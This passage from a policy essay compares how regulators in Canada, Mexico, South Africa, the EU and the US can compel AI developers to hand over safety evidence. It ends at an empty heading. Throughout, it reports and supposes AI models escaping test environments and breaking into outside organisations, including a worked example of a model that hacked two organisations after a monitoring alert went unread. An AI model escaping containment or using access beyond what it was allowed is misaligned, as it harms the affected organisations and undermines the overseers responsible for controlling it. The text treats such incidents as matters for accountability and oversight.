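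In 2019, Parliament gave the Canadian commissioner the power to make orders, but it kept the fresh court hearing she had wanted to end. Her successor, Caroline Maynard, rarely used this power at first. The figures below come from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Statistics* (2026), except for the last row, which comes from its *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year (April to March) | Orders about delay | Orders about refusals | Total |
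|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020–21 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2021–22 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 2022–23 | 135 | 22 | 157 |
| 2023–24 | 275 | 35 | 310 |
| 2024–25 | 329 | 46 | 375 |
| 2025–26 | 288 | 52 | 340 |

About 85% of the latest year's orders concerned lateness. They told institutions to answer by a certain date, as the law already required, and a commissioner can judge such cases by checking dates. The 52 orders on refusals are closer to what a dispute over safety evidence would involve, but they are a small part of the office's work. Maynard issued orders in fewer than 9% of the complaints her office investigated. In many of the others, the requester got an answer once her staff stepped in.

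Institutions generally comply with orders, but not always. In 2025–26, six institutions filed 22 court applications against orders, equal to about 6% of the orders issued. Eighteen concerned late responses to requests, and institutions dropped 16 applications of this kind during the year once they had answered the request.

Health Canada neither obeyed one order nor challenged it in court. The office had asked in 2015 for a way to register its orders as court orders, so that disobeying them would be contempt of court. Without that power, Maynard had to start a separate case in November 2025, asking a judge to compel the minister to act. She dropped it the following March, after the minister complied. By February 2026 the office had counted nine such cases since it began issuing orders.

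Maynard issued 63 orders against the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister. Only the Department of National Defence received more, with 67. In ten investigations, the Privy Council Office failed to tell her whether it would comply. It also withheld the signatures and initials of senior officials on internal documents because it considered them personal information. After losing, it released the signatures with the officials' consent, but still maintained that it had been right.

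Library and Archives Canada shows how hard these numbers are to interpret. Orders against it fell from 109 in 2023–24 to 16 two years later, and Maynard credits better leadership and more resources. But the February statistics list 13 court applications from the institution and 14 orders against it so far that year, so it was apparently fighting most of the orders it received.

Disputes over commercial secrets most closely resemble a case involving an AI developer, and they move slowly. Two requesters asked for a copy of a settlement that Canada signed with the Squamish Nation in 2000. The minister refused, partly to protect a third party's confidential commercial information. Information Commissioner Maynard ordered release of the whole agreement, and the minister went to court over both requests. One of the court cases is on hold until a judge decides a different dispute.

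### The abolition of Mexico's institute

Even an information commission with strong powers can be abolished, as Mexico's information institute was. The institute had once been an international model. Its decisions bound federal agencies, which, Neuman noted, could not challenge them in court. Scholars cited by Holsen and Pasquier thought its integrity came partly from being a new organisation with no past reputation to overcome.

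In 2023 Mexico's information institute, INAI, had too few commissioners to hold valid meetings for several months because President Andrés Manuel López Obrador refused to accept new appointments. A constitutional amendment published in December 2024 abolished the institute. A law of March 2025 moved its main duties to the federal anti-corruption ministry, which is part of the executive and now reviews the executive's refusals to release information.

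The same amendment removed several other autonomous regulators, and the government said it wanted to save money and end duplication, so revenge for unwelcome orders is too simple an explanation. The institute could issue binding decisions and was established in the constitution, but the government had enough votes to amend the constitution and abolish it. An AI commissioner created by ordinary statute would be easier to remove.

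### Records that companies hold

Freedom of information laws usually cover public authorities, which is the main obstacle to using them for AI. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Freedom of Information in the Administration* is typical in applying to the federal administration and covering private bodies only in narrow circumstances. Governments can sometimes extend a law to a company that does public work. A former Scottish commissioner urged ministers to do this more often, complaining in Local Government Lawyer's *Scottish Information Commissioner calls for action to halt erosion of FOI rights* that outsourcing was eroding the public's rights. Such extensions would not cover a frontier developer that tests its own model, because it is not running a public service.

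Requesters can ask a public authority for safety evidence that it already has. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act covers it. The Act's absolute exemption for confidences applies only to information that the authority obtained from somebody else. It could cover documents that a developer handed over, but probably not the institute's own test results, because its staff produced them. The institute could still claim that releasing the results would harm national security or the developer's commercial interests, but both exemptions are subject to the public-interest test.

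A commissioner can't order an authority to release records that the authority never received. A promise of secrecy can also defeat a later request. Swiss law exempts information that an outsider gave voluntarily to an authority that had promised to keep it secret. That exemption wouldn't cover logs that a regulator compelled a developer to produce, so the regulator would need another ground, such as business secrets, to withhold them. A developer therefore has some reason to volunteer a summary before anyone demands the originals. Whole classes of documents may also be exempt, as the European Commission claimed when it refused to release X's risk assessment.

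### South Africa's right to a company's records

South Africa's Promotion of Access to Information Act 2000 applies directly to private bodies. It gives people access to a company's record if they need it "for the exercise or protection of any rights" and no ground for refusal applies. They have to name the right and show why they need the record to exercise or protect it, whereas a request to a public body needs no reason.

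Two rulings by the country's Supreme Court of Appeal suggest that the outcome depends heavily on that need. In *Unitas Hospital v Van Wyk* (2006), a widow planning to sue a private hospital over her husband's death wanted an internal report on its nursing. The majority refused, reasoning that she could formulate her claim without it and that the act should not become a routine way to collect evidence before a lawsuit. In 2014 the court ruled against the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, which had refused to give a local environmental group the company's master plan for dealing with pollution at its Vanderbijlpark works. The group had relied on the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and the ruling came almost three years after its request.

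The second case is the better precedent for AI safety evidence because the group wanted to monitor a continuing danger to the public. The act also prevents a company from claiming commercial secrecy to withhold test results that would reveal a serious public safety or environmental risk. This rule does not cover preliminary tests done to develop testing methods.

Enforcement used to be weak because a requester who was refused had to go to the High Court, an arrangement Neuman listed as an example of her first model. In one 2002 case, South Africa's auditor-general estimated that defending a refusal had cost his office more than 300,000 rand, then close to $30,000. Since 2021 an Information Regulator has been able to investigate complaints and issue binding enforcement notices against companies as well as public bodies, which brings the country closer to the second model. But a notice would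 be hard to enforce against a Californian developer with no staff or property in South Africa, so the act is more useful to AI policy as a design that legislators in larger markets could copy.

### The withheld logs

Under an ordinary access law, an information commissioner could not order the developer, a private company, to hand its logs to the authority.

Under a law like South Africa's, either of the hacked organisations could ask for the logs to protect its own rights. It would need to explain why its own records were not enough, and it could fairly answer that only the logs show how long the developer had known. The authority could also apply, since the South African act lets public bodies acting in the public interest request a company's records to protect other people's rights.

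The developer's argument that AI law doesn't cover unreleased models would then be irrelevant, because the right of access depends on who needs the record and why. Its trade-secret argument would be hard to sustain, since a model that has broken into two organisations looks like a serious risk to public safety. The developer might reply that it was only running a preliminary test to develop its methods, and a commissioner would have to decide whether that was true.

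The argument that disclosure would be dangerous would be the hardest to overcome. The South African act allows a company to withhold material that would endanger the security of computer systems. An overriding public interest can defeat that ground, but release under an access law gives the record to a requester who may be free to publish it. An access law is therefore poorly suited to the authority, which only wants the record produced confidentially. A commissioner could order the company to release the monitoring alerts and the record of what staff did, without the attack steps, which would be enough to reveal an alert that went unread for two days.

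The newspaper's request for the ten-page summary fits a commissioner's ordinary work. The commissioner would read the summary, ask the authority for specific evidence of harm, and probably hear from the developer too. The authority's promise of confidentiality would count against release, especially if the developer had volunteered the document. If the commissioner found that the promise covered only a few technical passages, the authority would have to release the rest, appeal, or persuade a minister to use a veto where one exists. If the rest were released, the newspaper could report that, by the developer's account, staff had stopped the model within an hour of the first alert, but neither the newspaper nor the commissioner could check whether there had been an earlier alert.

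## The EU's AI Office and its power to demand evidence

Only the developer's own records could show whether there was an earlier alert. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand such records from the makers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the most advanced of these models may pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Their developers must also assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and, as Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets in Lisbon, have outside experts test the models.

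The act assigns some enforcement powers to the AI Office and others to the Commission, but the office is part of the Commission, so one institution holds them all. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity: to demand documents, to evaluate a model and to require changes. Fines back up all three.

### Demanding documents

Before making a formal demand, the AI Office may choose to hold a structured dialogue with the developer. The developer can't insist on one.

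Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission can send a developer a formal request for information. The request can cover the technical and safety documentation that the act already requires developers to draw up, and "any additional information" the Commission needs to assess compliance, which could include raw logs. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

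The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, advises the AI Office. When the panel needs information for its own work, it can also ask the Commission to send a request, but the Commission may decline.

Developers have to answer these requests. But the AI Office also oversees some AI systems, meaning products built on models, and according to a law-firm guide published by Mondaq, it can send the makers of those products a "simple" request, which they are free to ignore. If they reply, they can be fined for a misleading answer.

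### Getting access to the model

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this when a developer's answers are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the act. It can also test an advanced model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, and in that case the act doesn't require it to request information first.

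Article 92 says little about what access means beyond naming source code and APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses a model. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission begins with a decision that specifies the kind of access it wants, the conditions and the deadline. It may ask for:

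- the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves;
- its source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's internal state while using it;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand the weights merely because they are on the list. But the developer must not provide access that is too restricted to be useful. The decision can set minimum speeds, and the developer must remove technical constraints that would seriously impede the work. Those constraints probably include safety filters that make a public model refuse hacking tasks, since an evaluator who got only refusals would learn little about what the model could do without the filters.

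The Commission can also have the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that could read the evaluators' prompts might learn what the Commission suspected and prepare its defence, or train the next version to pass the same tests. The developer can reasonably object that logs also help it notice intruders, and that without them it would be harder to detect someone using an evaluator's stolen credentials.

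Articles 91 and 92 don't give the AI Office the power to inspect model developers' premises or interview people, so officials can't enter a developer's office and copy a server. They depend on the company to find the records and send them. According to Mondaq, the Office does have both powers in its cases about AI systems.

### Corrective measures and fines

As Christoph explains, if the AI Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A structured dialogue may come first here too. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no grounds for further action. EU competition law similarly lets a company settle without a finding that it broke the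 law.

A settlement of this kind could produce a steady supply of evidence if, for instance, the developer promised to send the AI Office its monitoring records every time a model escaped from a test environment. But it could also let a company avoid disclosing past events by making promises about the future. The European Commission's regulation offers some protection against this by letting the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or if the decision to close rested on incomplete or misleading information.

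In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including a block on releasing the model, even before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, and it has initial grounds to believe that the developer broke the law. This gives the Commission strong leverage, since a delayed release may cost a developer more than a fine would. The power may be open to challenge, because the regulation relies on two provisions that let the Commission set detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power, and the Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

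Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher one for companies with turnover above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The same maximum applies whether a developer breaks the act's main rules, ignores a request for information, gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a required measure. In each case the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

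Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore requests or deny access. The text of Article 101 doesn't support this. Mondaq attributes the same figures to Article 99, which covers misleading information about AI systems, so Christoph may have confused the two articles. If the maximum fine for hiding evidence were a third of the fine for the breach it would reveal, a guilty developer would have a good reason to hide it. A single maximum for both weakens that incentive, although the Commission may still set a lower fine for a refusal than for a dangerous breach.

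Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and consider its reply. The developer has at least 21 days to reply and can use at most 50 pages, not counting annexes that only supply evidence. It can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. After receiving the preliminary findings, it can also see the Commission's file, with protections for other people's secrets. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step it takes in an investigation, including a request for information, restarts that period, but the total is normally limited to ten years.

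### Whether the Commission can impose daily penalties

A wealthy company might decide that keeping its logs secret is worth a single fine. A penalty that grows each day until the company complies is a stronger incentive, but it's unclear whether the Commission can impose one on a model developer.

Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when setting "the fine or periodic penalty payment", which seems to imply that it can impose both. But the sentence granting the power mentions only fines, and the article sets a maximum only for fines. The European Commission's regulation is similarly inconsistent, because it sets time limits for imposing and collecting periodic penalties while its preamble describes Article 101 only as a power to fine.

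The more natural reading is that the power doesn't exist. A procedural regulation can't add a penalty that the act left out, and courts are reluctant to infer penalties from a passing phrase. When EU lawmakers wanted daily penalties in the DSA, they wrote a separate article granting and capping them. The Commission could still argue that the phrase in Article 101 would be meaningless without the power.

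Without daily penalties, the Commission might send a new request and treat another refusal as a separate offence. Before each fine, it would have to issue new preliminary findings and give the developer a chance to reply, so the pressure would build over months.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

On 31 July, The Financial Express reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed Commission officials about their models' break-ins. The Commission's power to compel them to provide evidence began two days later.

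The first formal requests, dated 24 August, came in two sets. Virkkunen described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies. Some later coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), connected the summer's incidents with requests to dozens of companies, which makes the safety inquiry seem broader than it was.

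Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Christoph notes that the Commission has similarly said it will trust companies more, and send them fewer requests, if they signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. This gives companies a reason to cooperate early. It also means that the developers on the best terms with the AI Office may receive the fewest requests backed by penalties.

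According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second one. Article 101 doesn't require a second request. The Commission may intend to send one anyway, which would let a developer refuse the first request without risking a fine.

The inquiry into the break-ins became public in October. On the 9th, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that Virkkunen told the panel the first requests had covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The same day, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about the attacks. On the 14th, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test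 over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of how the EU would enforce the act.

According to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report, which she had not independently verified, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, and the AI Office sent formal requests after judging them insufficient. If that is right, a regulator has already gone through the first stage of the withheld-logs example. What the voluntary documents lacked has not been made public, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies held something back or the office just had more questions.

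In Lisbon in November, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had written to both companies again on Friday 6 November. According to ECO, the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the act requires, but that the reports were incomplete. Bloomberg, however, says the Commission contacted the companies in October. Both dates could be correct, because KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says that each company received two requests. KultureGeek, a small French technology site, is also the only source for the date of the replies, 24 November. If that date is right, the companies took 18 days to answer the November questions and replied more than four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

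On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

Opening proceedings would start the formal process that can lead to a fine. It wouldn't give the Commission new ways to obtain evidence, because the Commission can already use its powers under Articles 91 to 93. So far it has relied on written questions to these two companies. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it has also told reporters that it is building its own secure test environments, which would let it check answers against the models' behaviour.

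The record is too short to show that the power works. Both companies answered, a better result than the Commission got with Mythos in the spring, when it could not compel answers. But both had already been cooperating, and neither is known to have refused a formal request, so the Commission has yet to show how it would respond to a refusal.

### One institution that investigates, decides and fines

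The Commission gathers the evidence, decides whether a developer broke the law and sets the fine. Its leaders are politicians who also propose laws and negotiate trade deals. Many countries would give at least part of this enforcement work to an independent agency.

The arrangement has the advantage of keeping expertise in one place. Officials who have spent months reading a company's replies can judge whether a new excuse makes sense, whereas a separate tribunal would have to start from the beginning. A frontier developer also can't play the Commission off against a more lenient national regulator. Christoph argues that enforcement of the EU's privacy law suffered because it was split among 27 countries' regulators, some of them underfunded and inconsistent with one another.

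The Commission also has the resources to take on very large companies. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under another digital law, according to etailment, even though President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of targeting American firms. Under the DSA, it opened proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers, although Christoph notes that none of its early cases under that law produced a fine in the first year. The AI Office itself is much smaller, with 140 staff in June, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

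The obvious objection is that the Commission judges its own cases. If a developer disputes the need for a log that the Commission has demanded, the Commission makes the first ruling on who is right, then sets any fine. Its officials have an interest in finding that they were entitled to the log. The developer's main protection is the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

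This objection seems more serious for fines than for demands. A mistaken fine could cost a developer billions, whereas a mistaken demand shows some confidential papers to officials who must protect them. The court can reconsider the amount of a fine, so its power covers the more serious mistake. That power is less useful to a developer that wants a neutral ruling before it hands anything over, since the fine comes after the refusal.

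Politicians' remarks can also make a fair process look unfair. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. In October, according to cash.ch, Virkkunen suggested that some companies' warnings about human extinction might be marketing, and said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not sell it. These remarks are reasonable for a minister, but her institution may soon have to decide whether two of those companies broke the law, and their lawyers could cite the remarks as evidence that it had prejudged the case.

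The AI Office also promotes European AI. On the European Commission's page about the Scientific Panel, the office invites European AI companies to present their products to a network of EU innovation centres. An American developer may question whether an office that helps its competitors should read its source code. Nothing public suggests that the office has misused evidence to help those competitors, but a separate safety agency wouldn't raise this concern.

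The greater danger may be that the Commission does too little. Bloomberg noted that the planned proceedings could worsen relations with Washington. During a trade dispute, the Commission might delay a case or accept weak commitments or a thin reply, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary caution. Judges can correct an excessive fine on appeal, but they have much less to review if the Commission never takes a decision.

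The Scientific Panel can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, and downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can file complaints. The Commission must hear from the complainant before it closes a case that began with a complaint. Neither the panel nor the providers can make the Commission demand a document or impose a fine. An independent agency would be better insulated from trade negotiators than the Commission is, but it might find it harder to stand up to a developer backed by its own government.

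### The withheld logs

Suppose that the AI Act covers models still in testing, which some lawyers doubt, and that the AI Office is the authority in the example.

The developer's ten-page summary would be the office's best starting point. A misleading statement in an informal letter may carry no penalty, because the act's fines for misleading information apply most clearly to formal requests. The office could therefore repeat its questions in a formal request under Article 91. It could ask for the complete logs and, separately, for a list of every alert from the monitoring software, showing when each was issued and when a staff member opened it.

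The developer's arguments about hazards and trade secrets would hardly apply to the separate list. If the company left out the alert that sat unread for two days, it would be giving a false answer to a formal question, and it could be fined even if the omission was only careless. The employee who overlooked the alert while writing the summary would probably check more thoroughly this time, and so would the company's lawyers.

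An accurate list would settle the main question without the logs. But if the list showed no earlier alert, the office would still need the logs to check it. The developer might say that ten pages and a list were all the office needed to assess compliance. The office could reply that it can't verify a summary without the underlying logs. The Commission would then rule on an argument made by its own officials.

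If the developer still refused, the Commission could ask for access to the model under Article 92 and repeat the test in a secure environment. The test might show that the model can escape and how it does so, but not when staff noticed the first escape. The regulation allows access to hosting infrastructure and any access that employees have, so evaluators might come across the old monitoring records. But the access has to be for evaluating the model, and a developer could object that the office was using it to search the company's files.

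The Commission could then issue preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days for a reply and impose a fine. If daily penalties are unavailable, a determined company could pay the fine and still withhold the logs. A threat to block the model's release would be more persuasive. If the Commission had initial evidence that the developer had failed to control a serious risk, it might block the release as an interim measure until it understood what had gone wrong. The developer would then need to produce the logs to get the model onto the market. This would work best against a company about to launch the model in Europe, since one that planned to keep it for internal use or sell it only elsewhere would have less to lose.

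The hacked organisations couldn't start any of this by right unless one of them built products on the developer's models and could complain as a downstream provider. Otherwise, they could only write to the AI Office and hope it acted.

The newspaper would be in much the same position as Fanta was with X's risk assessment. The Commission would hold the summary, might be investigating the company that wrote it, and would have a duty to protect any business secrets in it. The AI Office's new powers would not help the newspaper, because they let the Commission obtain evidence but give the public no right to see it.

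## American reviews, statutes and subpoenas

The United States has no federal law like Article 91, which is written for AI developers and backed by fines. Federal officials test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Several states require developers to file safety documents, and older laws let federal agencies demand records from companies in almost any industry. A bill in Congress would add licensed private inspectors with access to a developer's records and staff.

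### Testing by agreement

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. During the Biden administration, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government examine their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026, CAISI had reportedly completed dozens, some on unreleased models.

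President Trump made the arrangement more formal on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the order required a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and has kept it secret.

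A president can't create penalties by executive order unless Congress has already authorised them. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued a month before the order that a short voluntary test was about as far as existing law allowed. They also thought it would work. CAISI could start at once and spend two or three weeks on a model. If it found serious hacking skills, it could warn CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, which could help local governments and businesses prepare before criminals got hold of the model. They expected developers to agree because none would want to be the company that skipped the test before a wave of attacks.

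Voluntary testing may also encourage candour, since a company has less to fear from a tester that can't fine it. But Ball and Frazier say CISA would have to protect what it learned as carefully as it protects reports from security researchers, or developers would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

Another argument against a formal approval system is that it would give an official power over speech, since the product writes political essays and answers political questions. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, expects such an official to punish companies that are out of favour. Londoño also opposes the present review, but this objection is a reason to prefer a truly voluntary one.

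The argument from speed is convincing for a model's abilities, which testers can measure in 30 days. It is much weaker for records of past incidents. Testers examining a model before release learn how staff handled an earlier escape only if they ask and the company chooses to answer.

### Whether the review is really licensing

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, barring foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could enforce the ban only by shutting the models down for everyone, and they stayed down for 19 days. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. OpenAI got what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

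Critics on the left and the right reached similar conclusions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the programme "voluntary" in name only. Londoño thinks it may be worse than the drug-approval process it resembles, because the Food and Drug Administration at least follows an established procedure and must decide on technical grounds. Nobody has published what makes a model too dangerous to release. Londoño says the government justified the controls on Anthropic with verbal evidence, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get them lifted. De Mooy adds that about 100 organisations have early access to restricted models under unpublished criteria, and that officials reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

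The critics are right about the missing procedure. "Licensing" is a less exact description, at least of what happened to Anthropic, because the government withdrew a product that was already on sale and that it had never refused permission. By Londoño's own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials, who assured it that the model was safe. The episode is therefore weaker evidence for his inference that companies which refuse the tests will suffer for it than for the conclusion that cooperating doesn't protect a developer. This weakens the argument from candour, because a company has less reason to be frank if it can share everything and still lose its product overnight.

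The Center for American Progress concedes that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. Outsiders can't judge because they have no written reasons to examine. De Mooy considers security review before release reasonable in principle, but wants a fixed time limit after which the developer may release the model by default. She also wants a written explanation for each decision and an appeal to a different authority. She points out that rules can be public even if tests are secret, since export rules on encryption long combined published thresholds with secret methods of assessment.

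If a developer refuses to hand over a record, officials can accept the refusal or use a measure such as export controls, which would stop the product without getting them the record. Nobody in the process is responsible for deciding whether the refusal was justified.

### What the state laws collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American statute written for frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report on their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety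 incident to that office. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets a company black out passages of a document it publishes if this is needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't appoint anyone to check redactions. Keeping the full text preserves evidence for a later lawsuit, but the Office of Emergency Services has no general right to demand the logs behind a filing.

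California officials therefore mostly receive what the developer chooses to write. The attorney general can demand more through the state's general investigative subpoenas if there is some reason to suspect a violation. The definition of a critical safety incident makes such suspicions less likely, because loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into two companies without hurting anyone would probably not qualify, unless it had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

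New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its redaction rules resemble California's, and it also relies mainly on documents that the companies write themselves. An official who wanted the logs behind those documents would normally need a subpoena. But the new office can write regulations, so it may be able to ask developers to file more.

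Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three states' laws with a federal draft in June, when SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature. Auditors can read records that a state agency never receives, which is an advance on filings alone. California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Rules about auditors can improve what an audit finds, but officials get only the conclusions unless the law also gives them a right to the underlying evidence.

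### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would give federal officials such a right. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three classes. Each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table. The sums cover the previous three years.

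| Class | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; register; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
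| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire an independent verification organisation for continuous assessment |

An independent verification organisation is a licensed private body that audits a developer's safety claims. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would issue the licences and could revoke them. The organisation judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas the yearly auditor only checks whether the company followed its own framework. Because the developer hires and pays the organisation, conflicts of interest are a concern, and the bill leaves most rules on them to later regulations.

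The developer must give the verification organisation unredacted records, access to staff and systems, and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored, and the organisation must disclose any important limit on its access in its report. At least every six months, the organisation reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit the findings first. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident.

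The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact only what is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its own risk-prevention methods, public safety, national security or personal privacy. If the under secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considers a redaction too broad, the under secretary has 30 days to review it and may read the full text privately. This is one of the few procedures in American AI policy for ruling on a claim of secrecy. Journalists and researchers can't start a review. The procedure also doesn't cover reports that developers write about their own models, although the under secretary receives unredacted copies of those.

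On request, the developer and the verification organisation would also have to show the under secretary and the attorney general the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials. A developer that denies the verification organisation access faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Refusing officials access, however, is not on the list of offences that carry this penalty. The attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction, but a refusal might bring no fine until a judge ruled.

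The EU's act appears to have no daily penalty like the American one of $1 million, though that sum is small for the biggest companies. A year of refusal would cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that barely qualified as very large, but roughly a tenth of one per cent for Alphabet.

The bill also addresses some of the complaints about the White House review. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new findings. The developer could get a hearing on a provisional order and challenge a final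 one in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground in any other way. A president who cited a different ground, such as foreign access to a sensitive technology, might still be able to use export controls.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could presumably use that channel. But the bill doesn't protect employees from being fired for doing so, and the channel wouldn't cover a violation that hadn't yet caused an incident.

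Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of a clause that would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would let stricter state laws stand. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had still not been released.

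Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte hopes to pass an AI bill from the summer before the deadline. The bill it describes would give CAISI $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, so he may mean a different bill.

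### How an agency compels a company

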